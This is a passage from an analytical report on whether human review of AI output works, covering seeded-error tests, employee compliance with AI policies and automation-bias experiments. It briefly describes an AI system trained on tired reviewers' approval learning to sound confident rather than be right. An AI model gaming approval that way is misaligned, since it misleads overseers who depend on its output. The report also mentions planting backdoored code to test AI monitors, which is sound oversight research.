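The last type concerns who reviews the output. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits when the output is approved, and to drop targets that reward volume. An accounts manager with a bonus for fast payment shouldn't approve the invoice agent's payments. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in hiring, where a manager has to correct unfairness in the software's ranking but also invite only the candidates who look best. Separation is hardest for everyday chatbot use, where the user is usually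 also the overseer, but a colleague could at least check a sample of the output.

Several of these measures, including breaks, rotation and role separation, work even if the reviewer doesn't realize she is tired, which is an advantage over telling her to be careful. But the paper lists measures without establishing which are worth adopting in a given office. To find out, the office has to measure how well its reviewers do.

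### Measuring a review step with planted errors

An auditor could check oversight with a list. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives sample items, such as whether the overseer has had training and whether a stop button exists. But an office could satisfy every item even if its reviewers caught no errors. An auditor could instead watch overseers at work and count how often they detect errors and override them correctly. Such tests need people who know how to run them, and results from one workplace may not apply in another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat them, for instance after each software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, using tests where the checklist leaves doubt.

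The simplest test uses seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among the outputs that reviewers normally see. In the housing office it could work like this:

1. Someone outside the review team collects mistakes that the software has really made, such as an invented rent figure, a wrong appeal date or a missing remark about lost work.
2. She puts them into fictional applications, so that no real applicant can suffer, and adds these to the ordinary queue. The system blocks any letter or payment that would result.
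3. Handlers know that tests take place but not which files are tests. They have the usual time for each.
4. The office counts the errors they catch, tells them soon afterward which ones they missed, and retires errors that people have begun to recognize.

Suppose the handlers find 35 of 50 seeded errors, a catch rate of 70%. With only 50 errors, luck plays a large part, so the office should also work out a range. For a catch rate p from n errors, a common formula for the 95% interval (Wilson's) is:

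(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For 35 out of 50 errors, this gives a range of roughly 56% to 81%. If the result rose to 41 out of 50 after a training course, the office still couldn't rule out chance as the explanation. With 200 errors and the same 70% rate, the range would narrow to about 63% to 76%.

If 40 of 1,000 real outputs are wrong, reviewers who catch 70% of errors will stop 28 and let 12 through. Given the uncertainty in the catch rate, they could let through anywhere from 8 to 18. An error rate of 4% is plausible, since *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites rates of 1.47% for invented content and 3.45% for omissions in AI-written clinical summaries.

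A second reviewer may overlook the same errors as the first. If the first reviewer missed 12 errors and the second catches 70% of them, about 4 get through. If she catches only 30%, about 8 get through, and the office has paid for twice as much reviewing to stop about four more.

Shared blind spots are a problem, at least among AI reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions of information from a paper, which are hard to notice. A second human reviewer would probably add more if she started from the applicant's original documents and didn't know what the first had decided.

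The catch rate also depends on how much checking the reviewer has time to do. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures and at most one planted error. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up one line in the companies' accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. The experiment didn't test human reviewers, but the housing office should expect something similar. The office can't use a 70% catch rate measured at 30 minutes per score to predict what handlers would catch in three minutes.

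### What airports have learned from planted threats

Airports have used this method on a large scale. Their software inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener reacts. Many countries require this testing, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

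Screeners who found more of the planted images were also more likely to catch testers carrying real prohibited items, so the method measures something useful. But screeners did better on the planted images than on the real items, of which they caught 79%. Some planted images look artificial and are too easy to spot. Similarly, an office that catches 70% of its seeded errors probably catches a smaller share of real ones, unless the seeded errors are just as hard to spot.

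Comparing individuals takes far more tests than most offices could run. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 images per screener before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people rather than luck. By the end of the study they needed 189, because most screeners scored so high that their results differed little. For decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, the researchers recommend a stricter standard, which requires even more images. If the housing office seeded 12 errors a week into its 600 scores, it would use six hours of handlers' time a week and have 50 results in about a month, enough to measure its review process. Giving all 30 handlers 100 tests each would take nearly five years, so the office has no fair way to rank them.

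Planted errors may also improve the performance they measure. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, and the airport showed a planted threat in 2.9% of bags partly to keep screeners expecting one. If an office runs a test for a month and then stops, its catch rate may drop.

The office also needs to know how often reviewers reject correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. Suppose the handlers who stop 28 errors also reject 5% of the 960 correct outputs, raising 48 false alarms. A second look at a false alarm takes a few minutes, but if the handler reverses a correct approval without one, an applicant loses money. The airport study couldn't include false alarms and Litvak didn't measure them, so an office that copies either design should add them.

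AI companies have the same gap in their own work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a backdoor, across AI agents' activity, then counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. As of November 2026, no company had published such a test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

### Two warning signs, and how they mislead

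Between tests, an employer can monitor data its systems already record. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the work becomes more complicated. They also suggest tracking how often the reviewer disagrees with the system. A falling rate may mean that she has stopped checking its work.

Review time can fall for harmless reasons. A handler who has read 500 letters knows where the mistakes usually are, and a better screen layout saves time. Steady review time is also weak evidence of careful review, because a handler who knows her employer is timing her can leave the file open while she does something else.

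Falling disagreement is harder to interpret. Leaving out false alarms, the number of objections equals the number of errors multiplied by the catch rate, so it falls by the same amount when the system improves as when the reviewer gets worse:

| Situation, per 1,000 outputs | Errors | Catch rate | Objections | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 70% | 28 | 12 |
| The system improves | 20 | 70% | 14 | 6 |
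| The reviewer tires | 40 | 35% | 14 | 26 |

A manager who sees objections drop from 28 to 14 can't tell whether the office has halved its mistakes or more than doubled them. The office can find out by seeding errors, because it then knows how many there were to find. Setting a minimum rate of disagreement would make things worse. Green notes that some official guidance treats a reviewer who nearly always agrees as a sign that the decision is really automated, which gives reviewers a reason to object for show.

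An organization can also check its oversight by tracking errors that surface later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record what kind of review each output received, then track the defects people later find in it, including how serious they are and how long they took to appear. The housing office could do the same with refusals reversed on appeal. This evidence comes from real errors, though it arrives late and leaves out applicants who never appeal.

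### Will the problem solve itself?

One objection to the view that overseers need this much support is that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorize actions while it works through a long plan. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The tools do differ, but some of the evidence for lasting harm is thin, consisting of blog posts, a Reddit thread and a study of brain activity in people writing essays. The airport data also give the objection some support, because screeners found more planted threats over the years, though part of the improvement may have come from familiarity with the images. But the screeners learned immediately whether they had been right, and most people who review AI output never hear about the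 errors they missed. People may adapt to agents if their employer provides that feedback, but this seems much less likely without it.

Others think better tools will be enough, such as clearer explanations and fuller records of what the agent did. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and several of their own measures are tools. But they argue that explanations can mislead a reviewer who has lost the skill to question them, and that a better interface can't fix an impossible quota, an unqualified reviewer or the approval fatigue that builds up over a long session. The point about quotas is hard to dispute. Tools that reduce what people have to review are still a better answer than tools that explain more, because a control such as a payment limit works even when the approver is tired.

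The most ambitious objection is that developers will eventually align AI systems so well that nobody has to watch them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances no one has demonstrated, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They also see a problem with the usual training method, in which a system learns from people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, the system may learn to sound confident, and its high approval ratings will hide this.

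The warning about training is the strongest part of this reply. The appeal to existing law is weaker, because a legal requirement doesn't show that oversight works, which was Green's complaint. The objectors are also right about very reliable systems. If only one output in 1,000 were wrong, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors would usually stop it, but if she also wrongly reversed 1% of the correct outputs, she would introduce about ten new errors. Unless that one error could be catastrophic, the office would do better to check a sample and spend the handlers' time elsewhere. But it could know this only by first measuring how often the system and its reviewers make mistakes.

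## Do employees follow AI policies?

The case for starting with written rules depends on staff mostly following them. If they don't, the insurer's table of data and tools will have little effect, and the firm would do better to work on technical limits or a better licensed chatbot. But even a rule that kept only half of the client files out of public chatbots would easily be worth the few days it took to write. An employer therefore needs to know how many people break the rules and whether having a rule lowers that number. Surveys put the share who break them anywhere from a tenth to three-quarters of workers, but they are much weaker evidence on whether rules make a difference.

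In the largest survey, almost half of employees who used AI admitted breaking their employer's policies with it, and 57% had concealed their use, for instance by presenting AI output as their own. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and January 2025. About two-thirds had jobs. The sample included about 1,000 people per country, drawn from research panels and matched to national statistics on age, gender and region. Employees were given a list of behaviors and reported how often they had done each one at work, from "never" to "very often".

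These percentages include people who answered "rarely". For example, 48% had put company information into a public AI tool, 14% rarely and 34% at least sometimes. The figures also leave out the 27% of employees who never use AI at work. About 25% of all employees (0.34 × 0.73) upload company information at least sometimes, which is about half the headline figure.

Employees can also hide their AI use without breaking the rules. An Australian finance official who reviews a routine AI draft and sends it without comment has followed her department's policy. Staff have reasons to keep quiet even where AI is welcome. In a spring 2026 experiment, Atlassian, which sells teamwork software, had 961 American office workers judge the same email, and concluded that people who admit using AI risk looking lazy. The 57% is therefore a poor measure of rule-breaking, but it shows that managers can't rely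 on staff to disclose their AI use.

### Why the surveys disagree

Deloitte's survey of 25,000 British workers gives a much lower figure. Almost one in ten had used an AI tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of, according to Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026). PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026) reports a much higher figure. Two-thirds of those who had used AI for work had used it when they believed company policy forbade it. Wakefield Research ran that survey in April 2026 for PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT failures. It covered 1,250 office staff outside IT, at companies with at least $500 million in revenue, in the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan.

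Most other surveys fall between the two. Deloitte's *Workforce Trust with AI* (2025) surveyed a different group of about 17,000 workers. MarketingProfs describes a poll of 1,003 employed Americans by the technology news site Cybernews, and Balakrishnan (2026) describes a global Thomson Reuters poll of professionals. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* covers Lenovo's survey of 6,000 employees, and Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* covers a May 2026 poll of 1,020 employees. Hale's *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (2026) gives a monthly figure.

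| Source | Whom the percentage describes | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims Journal, on Deloitte | UK workers | A tool the employer had banned or would disapprove of | Almost 10% |
| Help Net Security, on Lenovo | Staff of large organizations | AI use outside the IT department's control | 20% to 33% |
| Balakrishnan, on Thomson Reuters | Professionals | Unsanctioned tools | Over 33% |
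| Deloitte | Workers whose employer offers generative AI | Unapproved tools | 43% |
| Hale | Workers | Unapproved tools, every month | 50% |
| MarketingProfs, on Cybernews | Employed US adults | Tools the employer hasn't approved | 59% |
| PagerDuty | Office staff at large firms who have used AI for work | AI use they believed was against policy | 66% |
| Human Resources Director | Employees | AI tools they found for themselves | 76% |

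The percentages differ partly because they describe different groups. Deloitte's 43% includes people who use no AI at work. Among those who do use it, 5,252 of 9,119, or 58%, use unapproved tools. In the British survey, 63% of workers had used AI at work, so almost one in ten workers is about 15% of those who could have broken a rule about it.

"Unapproved" also covers different situations. In the poll that produced the 76%, 52% of employees said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones. Someone in that position who opens ChatGPT has found her own tool but may not have broken any rule. In the Cybernews poll, 57% said their direct manager knew about the unapproved tools and supported their use. These employees may be breaking the IT department's policy with their manager's approval. According to a chart heading in the article on the British survey, nearly a quarter of workers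 use "unsanctioned" tools, more than twice the article's figure for banned or disapproved ones. The rest may be using tools on which their employer has never taken a position.

None of this accounts for the whole gap between Deloitte and PagerDuty. PagerDuty's (2026) British figure for people who had used AI at work is 63%, about four times the 15% implied by Deloitte's survey. The wording doesn't explain the gap, since "would disapprove of" should bring in more cases. The samples probably explain some of it. PagerDuty surveyed only 250 people in Britain, all office workers at large companies, which have more rules to break than a café or a small builder.

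There is also reason to doubt PagerDuty's number. Of the people who had broken the rules, 48% said they had faced formal consequences such as a warning. That would mean companies had formally disciplined about 32% of all AI users in the survey (0.66 × 0.48). But in a report from the software company WalkMe, only 21% of workers had ever been warned about AI policy, according to Fortune (2026). Some PagerDuty respondents may have counted a reminder email as a warning, or answered carelessly.

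The sponsors of these surveys mostly benefit from high numbers. Microsoft's *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* found that 71% of British employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, and Microsoft sells a tool that employers can approve instead. KPMG and Deloitte sell advice on governing AI, though the Melbourne researchers conducted their study independently of KPMG. Deloitte had no obvious reason to report a low figure, which makes its British result somewhat more believable. But people tend to underreport their own misconduct, even in anonymous surveys.

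Records of actual use avoid that problem. According to Claims Journal, the data security firm Cyberhaven, which tracks data movements at hundreds of companies, found that a third of employees used AI through personal accounts and that almost 40% of AI interactions involved sensitive data. Cyberhaven's customers aren't typical employers, and personal accounts aren't always forbidden. But a third is a sensible working assumption for the insurer, whose staff are office workers with daily access to chatbots. At that rate, about 100 of its 300 employees would be using AI outside the approved accounts.

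### Does having a policy change behavior?

Gillespie and colleagues also found that breaches such as uploading company information were most common among AI users whose employer had banned generative AI (67%). The rate was 56% where a policy guided its use, 38% among those who didn't know whether there was a policy, and 33% where there was none. The researchers suggest that bans may be ineffective and that having a policy doesn't guarantee compliance.

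This doesn't necessarily mean that policies cause misconduct. Employees with more rules have more to break, and a company may have adopted a ban because people were already pasting in client files. The percentages also cover only people who use AI, so a ban that stopped most employees from using it would leave only those who defied it in the calculation.

Suppose the insurer has no AI policy, 200 of its 300 staff use AI, and 33% of those users (66 people) mishandle company data. The firm then bans AI, and the rate among those who keep using it rises to 67%. If 90 people keep using it, about 60 of them mishandle data, which is fewer than before even though the rate has doubled. At these rates, the ban increases the number of people mishandling data only if 99 or more keep using AI. An employer can't determine from the survey whether it would reach that threshold.

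For *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), Nirschl, Glas and colleagues surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT for work. They recruited participants by email and through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The answers date from about the beginning of 2024, when few companies had an enterprise version of ChatGPT. Of the participants, 103 said their organization had a policy on generative AI, and the other 121 said it had none or that they knew of none.

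Participants judged eleven statements about how ChatGPT stores and processes data. They got 36% right on average, and 90% wrongly believed that OpenAI guaranteed to anonymize their personal information. People with a policy at work scored slightly higher (a weak correlation of 0.15), but still got fewer than 40% of the statements right. They also used ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks, though this correlation was also weak (0.23).

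Nirschl and colleagues found no clear difference in behavior between rules about how to use the tool, such as removing names first, and rules about who may use it, such as only certain departments. They concluded that having a policy matters more than what it contains, but their sample is too small to support this. With 103 people, researchers would miss a correlation of 0.15 about two times in three, and that is as large as the link they reported between policies and knowledge. Participants could also report several kinds of rule at once, which blurred the comparison.

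The study didn't measure whether employees followed the policies. It included only people who already used ChatGPT at work, so it left out anyone a policy had deterred from using it. Nirschl and colleagues acknowledge that organizations with policies may already have been more aware of privacy. Causation could also run the other way, with employers writing policies after they notice staff using ChatGPT for many tasks.

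DORA, Google's research program on software teams, found a much larger effect. In *Helping developers adopt generative AI*, Villalba, DeBellis and Harvey report 451% more AI adoption in organizations with an acceptable-use policy than in those without. They used 1,000 survey responses from developers and people in similar jobs, who estimated what percentage of their team's work AI had supported over the past three months. They then used a statistical model to compare teams with no policy to teams where one was thoroughly in place, adjusting for the organization's size, its industry, the respondent's experience with AI and the employer's other efforts to promote AI use.

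An increase of 451% means multiplying by 5.51. Since no team can use AI for more than 100% of its work, the teams without a policy must have started at 18% or less. A rise from 10% to 55% would fit. The result therefore describes teams that went from hardly using AI to using it a lot. That could be good for a software company, but it isn't evidence of compliance, because a team could use AI for half of its work and still break the policy every day by pasting customer data into it.

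The adjustments don't establish cause either, because a company that is serious about AI will probably buy licenses, appoint someone to run the project and write a policy in the same few months. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025) found that many organizations give developers AI tools but fewer provide training or clear policies, so the ones with a policy may well be better organized in other ways. The effects of more specific rules were less certain. DORA (2025) couldn't tell whether privacy guidelines or rules on when and where to use AI raised or lowered adoption. This also counts somewhat against the idea that the content of a policy hardly matters.

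### Bans, licensed tools and training

Comparisons over time are better evidence than comparisons between employers, because the same people appear before and after a change. Italy's data protection authority made such a comparison possible in spring 2023, when it had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky tracked the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians used tools for getting around internet blocks more. A national block differs from an employer's ban, and programmers find workarounds more easily than claims handlers do, but the study suggests that a ban on a useful tool can work for a few days and then lose much of its effect.

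Predictions about workplace bans are less reliable. Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software, says that 48% of employees would keep using AI even if their employer banned it, and that 45% find workarounds when it is restricted. According to Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026), Teramind surveyed 300 security leaders. If the figures on employees come from that survey, they are managers' guesses. Even employees' own answers about a ban would only be statements of intent, made when their jobs were not at risk.

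Giving employees an AI tool doesn't stop them from using others. Deloitte's 43% figure covers only workers whose employers provided generative AI, and about nine in ten of those who used unapproved tools also used approved ones. The figure fell to 37% in the next quarter, but trust in employers' AI and the availability of the tools fell too, so the decline may have had nothing to do with better compliance. The two surveys did not test the effect of any particular rule or product.

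Experiments that give employees licenses for AI tools have mostly measured productivity. "Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI" (2025), by economists at Microsoft and Harvard, reports on a trial in which randomly chosen employees at dozens of large firms received Microsoft's Copilot. Those who used it spent less time on email. The same design could test whether a licensed tool reduces employees' use of public chatbots, but researchers would have to record that use too.

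Training employees to resist phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords, has had disappointing results. Researchers at the University of California San Diego sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,000 employees of the university's health system over eight months. They randomly assigned employees to get either no training or one of several kinds of training after a mistake. Training lowered the failure rate by less than two percentage points. A clear explanation may do more good for AI policies, because pasting a file into a chatbot is a more deliberate act than clicking on a deceptive link. An employer should still measure the effect before relying on an annual course.

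### Careless staff or missing tools

Managers tend to explain violations in one of two ways. Some think staff are careless, because they don't know the rules or don't take the risk seriously. Others think staff break the rules because the employer has no approved tool that does the job as well. The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| What the employer does | If staff are careless | If good tools are missing |
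|---|---|---|
| Explains the rules and the risk | Violations fall | Staff understand the rule and keep breaking it |
| Licenses a good tool, with no new training | Old habits mostly continue | Use of public tools drops, mainly for tasks the new tool does well |
| Blocks public tools on work laptops | Most people stop, because the shortcut is no longer easy | Many switch to their phones |

Employees' own accounts suggest that they use unapproved AI tools because the approved ones don't meet their needs. In Deloitte's survey, 45% of those using unapproved tools said these were easier to access than the approved ones, 42% said they were more familiar, and 37% said they were better and more accurate. In PagerDuty's survey, 44% had used AI to get around the limits of approved tools and half had used personal devices for AI work, which is more effort than carelessness alone would explain.

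These accounts also flatter the people who give them. The reasons Deloitte lists are all advantages of the unapproved tool, and few people would volunteer that they didn't think about the risk. Only 12% of users of unapproved tools cited better data privacy, so most weren't claiming to have made a safer choice. People mention carelessness more readily when they talk about others. ITPro's *Workers are using generative AI tools on the sly* describes an earlier Deloitte survey in which 40% of generative AI users thought that colleagues used it without approval because they saw no risk, and 31% because they doubted that the company could check.

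Some violations happen simply because the employer never made the rules clear. The WalkMe report found that 34% of workers didn't know which tools their employer had approved. In the Melbourne study, 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. A new license won't help people who don't know it exists, and calling them careless seems unfair.

Unequal enforcement may matter as well. A claims handler who sees her director using a personal chatbot account in a meeting learns that the written rule is optional. In the Cybernews poll, executives and senior managers were the most likely to report using unapproved tools, though they presumably know the policy and can get a license if they want one. In PagerDuty's survey, 81% believed their company had different rules for leaders or applied the rules to them differently.

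Missing or inferior tools seem to best explain why people knowingly break the rules, and unclear rules explain many of the other violations. This is a reason for the insurer to announce the table and the licensed chatbot on the same day, with a link from one to the other. It is also a reason not to rely on a ban for long, as Samsung seems to have concluded. However, most of this evidence is self-reported.

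### An experiment with network logs

An employer with many branches could get a much better answer by introducing its policy in stages. Suppose a larger insurer has 24 branches with 50 staff each. It records connections to AI services from work computers for two months, without reading what anyone types. It then introduces the policy in four randomly chosen branches each month, so that all 24 have it after six months. It uses a separate random draw to set when each branch gets a licensed chatbot.

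Each month, the insurer compares the branches that have the policy with those still waiting for it, and each branch with its own past. If a popular new chatbot comes out in the third month, it affects every branch, so the insurer won't mistake its effect for the policy's. Because the chatbot arrives on a separate schedule, the insurer can also estimate the policy's effect without it. The main measure is the share of staff who connect to an unapproved AI service in a given week.

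The study needs many branches because colleagues copy each other. If the correlation between people in the same 50-person branch is 0.05, the effective sample size for a simple comparison between branches is the number of employees divided by 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05, or 3.45. The 1,200 employees therefore provide about as much information as 350 unconnected people would. Comparing each branch with its own past recovers some of the lost information. The original insurer, with 300 staff in one building, couldn't run this study alone, but several firms of its size could run it together.

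Network logs don't cover private phones, so a drop in connections might only mean that people had switched devices. An anonymous survey before and after the change can check for this without asking anyone to admit to it. Half of the staff get a list of four harmless habits and report only how many apply to them. The other half get the same list with a fifth item, "I have put work material into a chatbot on my own phone." If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% of staff have done it. With 600 people on each list, that estimate could be off by ten percentage points or more, so the survey would detect a large move to phones but not a small one.

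If unapproved connections fall after a branch receives the policy, and phone use doesn't rise, written rules work even without a new tool. If unapproved connections fall only once the branch has the chatbot, the employer should buy licenses before spending more time on the policy's wording.

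## Do human reviewers catch AI errors?

Laws and staff policies that require a person to review AI output rely on that person to notice mistakes. A benefits office can tolerate software that is wrong 4% of the time if reviewers catch most of the errors. Otherwise, it pays for the review and still gets the software's mistakes. In hiring, reviewers' accuracy affects many applicants. The University of Washington (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organizations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject anyone without human review.

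In experiments, how often people catch AI errors varies widely. Under some conditions they resisted nine in ten wrong answers, while under others they got only one case in five right after the AI misled them. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether reviewers had anything besides the AI's answer to judge by.

### Doctors with bad advice

The cleanest way to test whether reviewers catch AI errors is to give some of them wrong advice on purpose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that did this in summer 2025. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations.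 For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

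The 14-point gap is an average over six cases, three of which contained no planted error. If the flawed advice did no harm in those three, the gap in the other three was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read its advice was probably larger still. But every doctor had access to AI, so the trial doesn't show whether they would have done better without it.

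In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries first answered each question alone. They then saw an answer from an AI system that searches medical literature and cites its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could revise their own. The system made its errors without any being planted for the study.

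Doctors' accuracy across 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI's answer. They went from wrong to right 110 times and from right to wrong 23 times. The results were less reassuring for the 48 decisions in which a doctor started with the right answer and the AI disagreed. Doctors kept their answer in 31 of these (65%). They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

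Those last figures rest on few cases, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so a doctor who already found the answer convincing may have read the source more generously. Still, the finding fits with research collected by Mitchell and colleagues, in which people took the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. A citation helps a reviewer only if she reads it critically, and even the doctors in this study, who were instructed to do so, missed some errors.

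### Better than the person, worse than the machine

A reviewer working with AI can do better than she would alone and still make the AI's output worse. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. According to *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), it found that people working with AI did significantly worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mostly in making decisions, while there were gains in creating content. When the AI was better alone, adding a person usually lowered its performance, and when the person was better alone, the team usually beat both. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear overall effect in either direction.

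Newer trials pair people with language models that often outperform them. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews several in medicine. In one, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted the AI before or after forming an opinion, but there was no clear evidence that doctors using AI did better than the AI alone.

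The dermatology study supports the same conclusion. Its figures imply that the AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while the doctors who could see its answers were right in 82.6%. The doctors avoided 31 of the AI's mistakes, but their final answer was wrong 67 times when the AI's was right. Adding a human reviewer may therefore fail to raise average accuracy. A reviewer could still be worth having to catch the few errors that do serious harm, or because someone has to be accountable for the decision.

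### Bias that no single case reveals

In hiring, a reviewer can check every file carefully and find nothing to object to. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 Americans to screen résumés for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two were white men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, all equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified and included to disguise the experiment's purpose.

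Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or when the recommendations favored neither group. When the researchers simulated an AI that strongly preferred one group, participants followed it about 90% of the time. When the simulated preference was milder, based on bias measured in real language models, participants' choices closely matched it. In some conditions, this happened even when participants thought the recommendations were poor.

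The participants were recruited online and had little at stake, which probably made them more compliant than a recruiter whose colleagues will have to work with the new hire. But in an exploratory analysis, experience with hiring made no difference, because with four equal candidates, following the AI is reasonable in any one round. The discrimination only appears when someone counts the choices over many rounds, and a reviewer who sees one shortlist at a time can't do that, however alert she is.

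Professionals can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good and bad advice alike. In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well the applicants they chose had performed.

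The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to three groups. The first decided without AI recommendations. The second got recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The third got recommendations from a "generic" model that used both, favoring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

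Participants followed the two models equally often, so the warning made little difference. They didn't follow either model closely. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

A weak influence still changed who got chosen. Professionals deciding alone somewhat favored women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic one. In all three groups, Germans favored Germans and Italians favored Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the overseers showed aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias, and that oversight didn't prevent the generic model from discriminating.

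The models in this experiment were simple statistical ones that gave grades, and a chatbot's fluent written argument might have persuaded people more. But the result suggests that override rates can mislead. A manager at one of these banks would have seen staff overriding the AI all the time and might have concluded that they were supervising it well.

### Mistakes that got through at work

Court filings are the best-documented failures to catch AI errors outside the laboratory, because legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about filings that contained material invented by AI, most often citations to cases that don't exist (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database held about 712 decisions in late December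 2025. By October 10, 2026, it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal technology vendor.

Recent sanctions for AI errors in court cases range from a few thousand dollars to removal from the case. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware magistrate judge found that three attorneys had broken professional rules and fined two of them $3,000. The judge did not fine the third, a local lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California attorney from a case and ordered him or his side to pay up to $10,000 of the opponents' costs.

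The count doesn't give a catch rate, because it includes people who represented themselves and leaves out fakes that nobody noticed, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers now draft with AI. Judges may also be looking harder for fakes than they did in 2023. But the cases involving lawyers show that lawyers don't reliably make a check that takes a few minutes, even when they have a professional duty to do it, must sign the filing and could be fined. Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, examined 114 of these cases and found that they overwhelmingly involved solo practitioners and small firms, where there may be no colleague to read the draft.

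Invented cases are also easier to catch, because anyone can look them up. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) worried more about real cases cited for points they don't support. One had asked a commercial legal tool whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity. The tool gave a plausible answer and cited a real case, but the case didn't support the answer. A reviewer who only confirms that the case exists would approve that answer.

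In 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to refund the final installment of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the country's employment department. The report reviewed the computer system that penalizes welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, had found that it cited works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a judgment in the Robodebt litigation. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o. The department said the substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

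The report had passed through the consultancy and the department before publication. Rudge noticed the problem because the report credited a colleague with a book outside her field. Someone without that knowledge would have had to do the tedious work of looking up every reference, and evidently nobody did.

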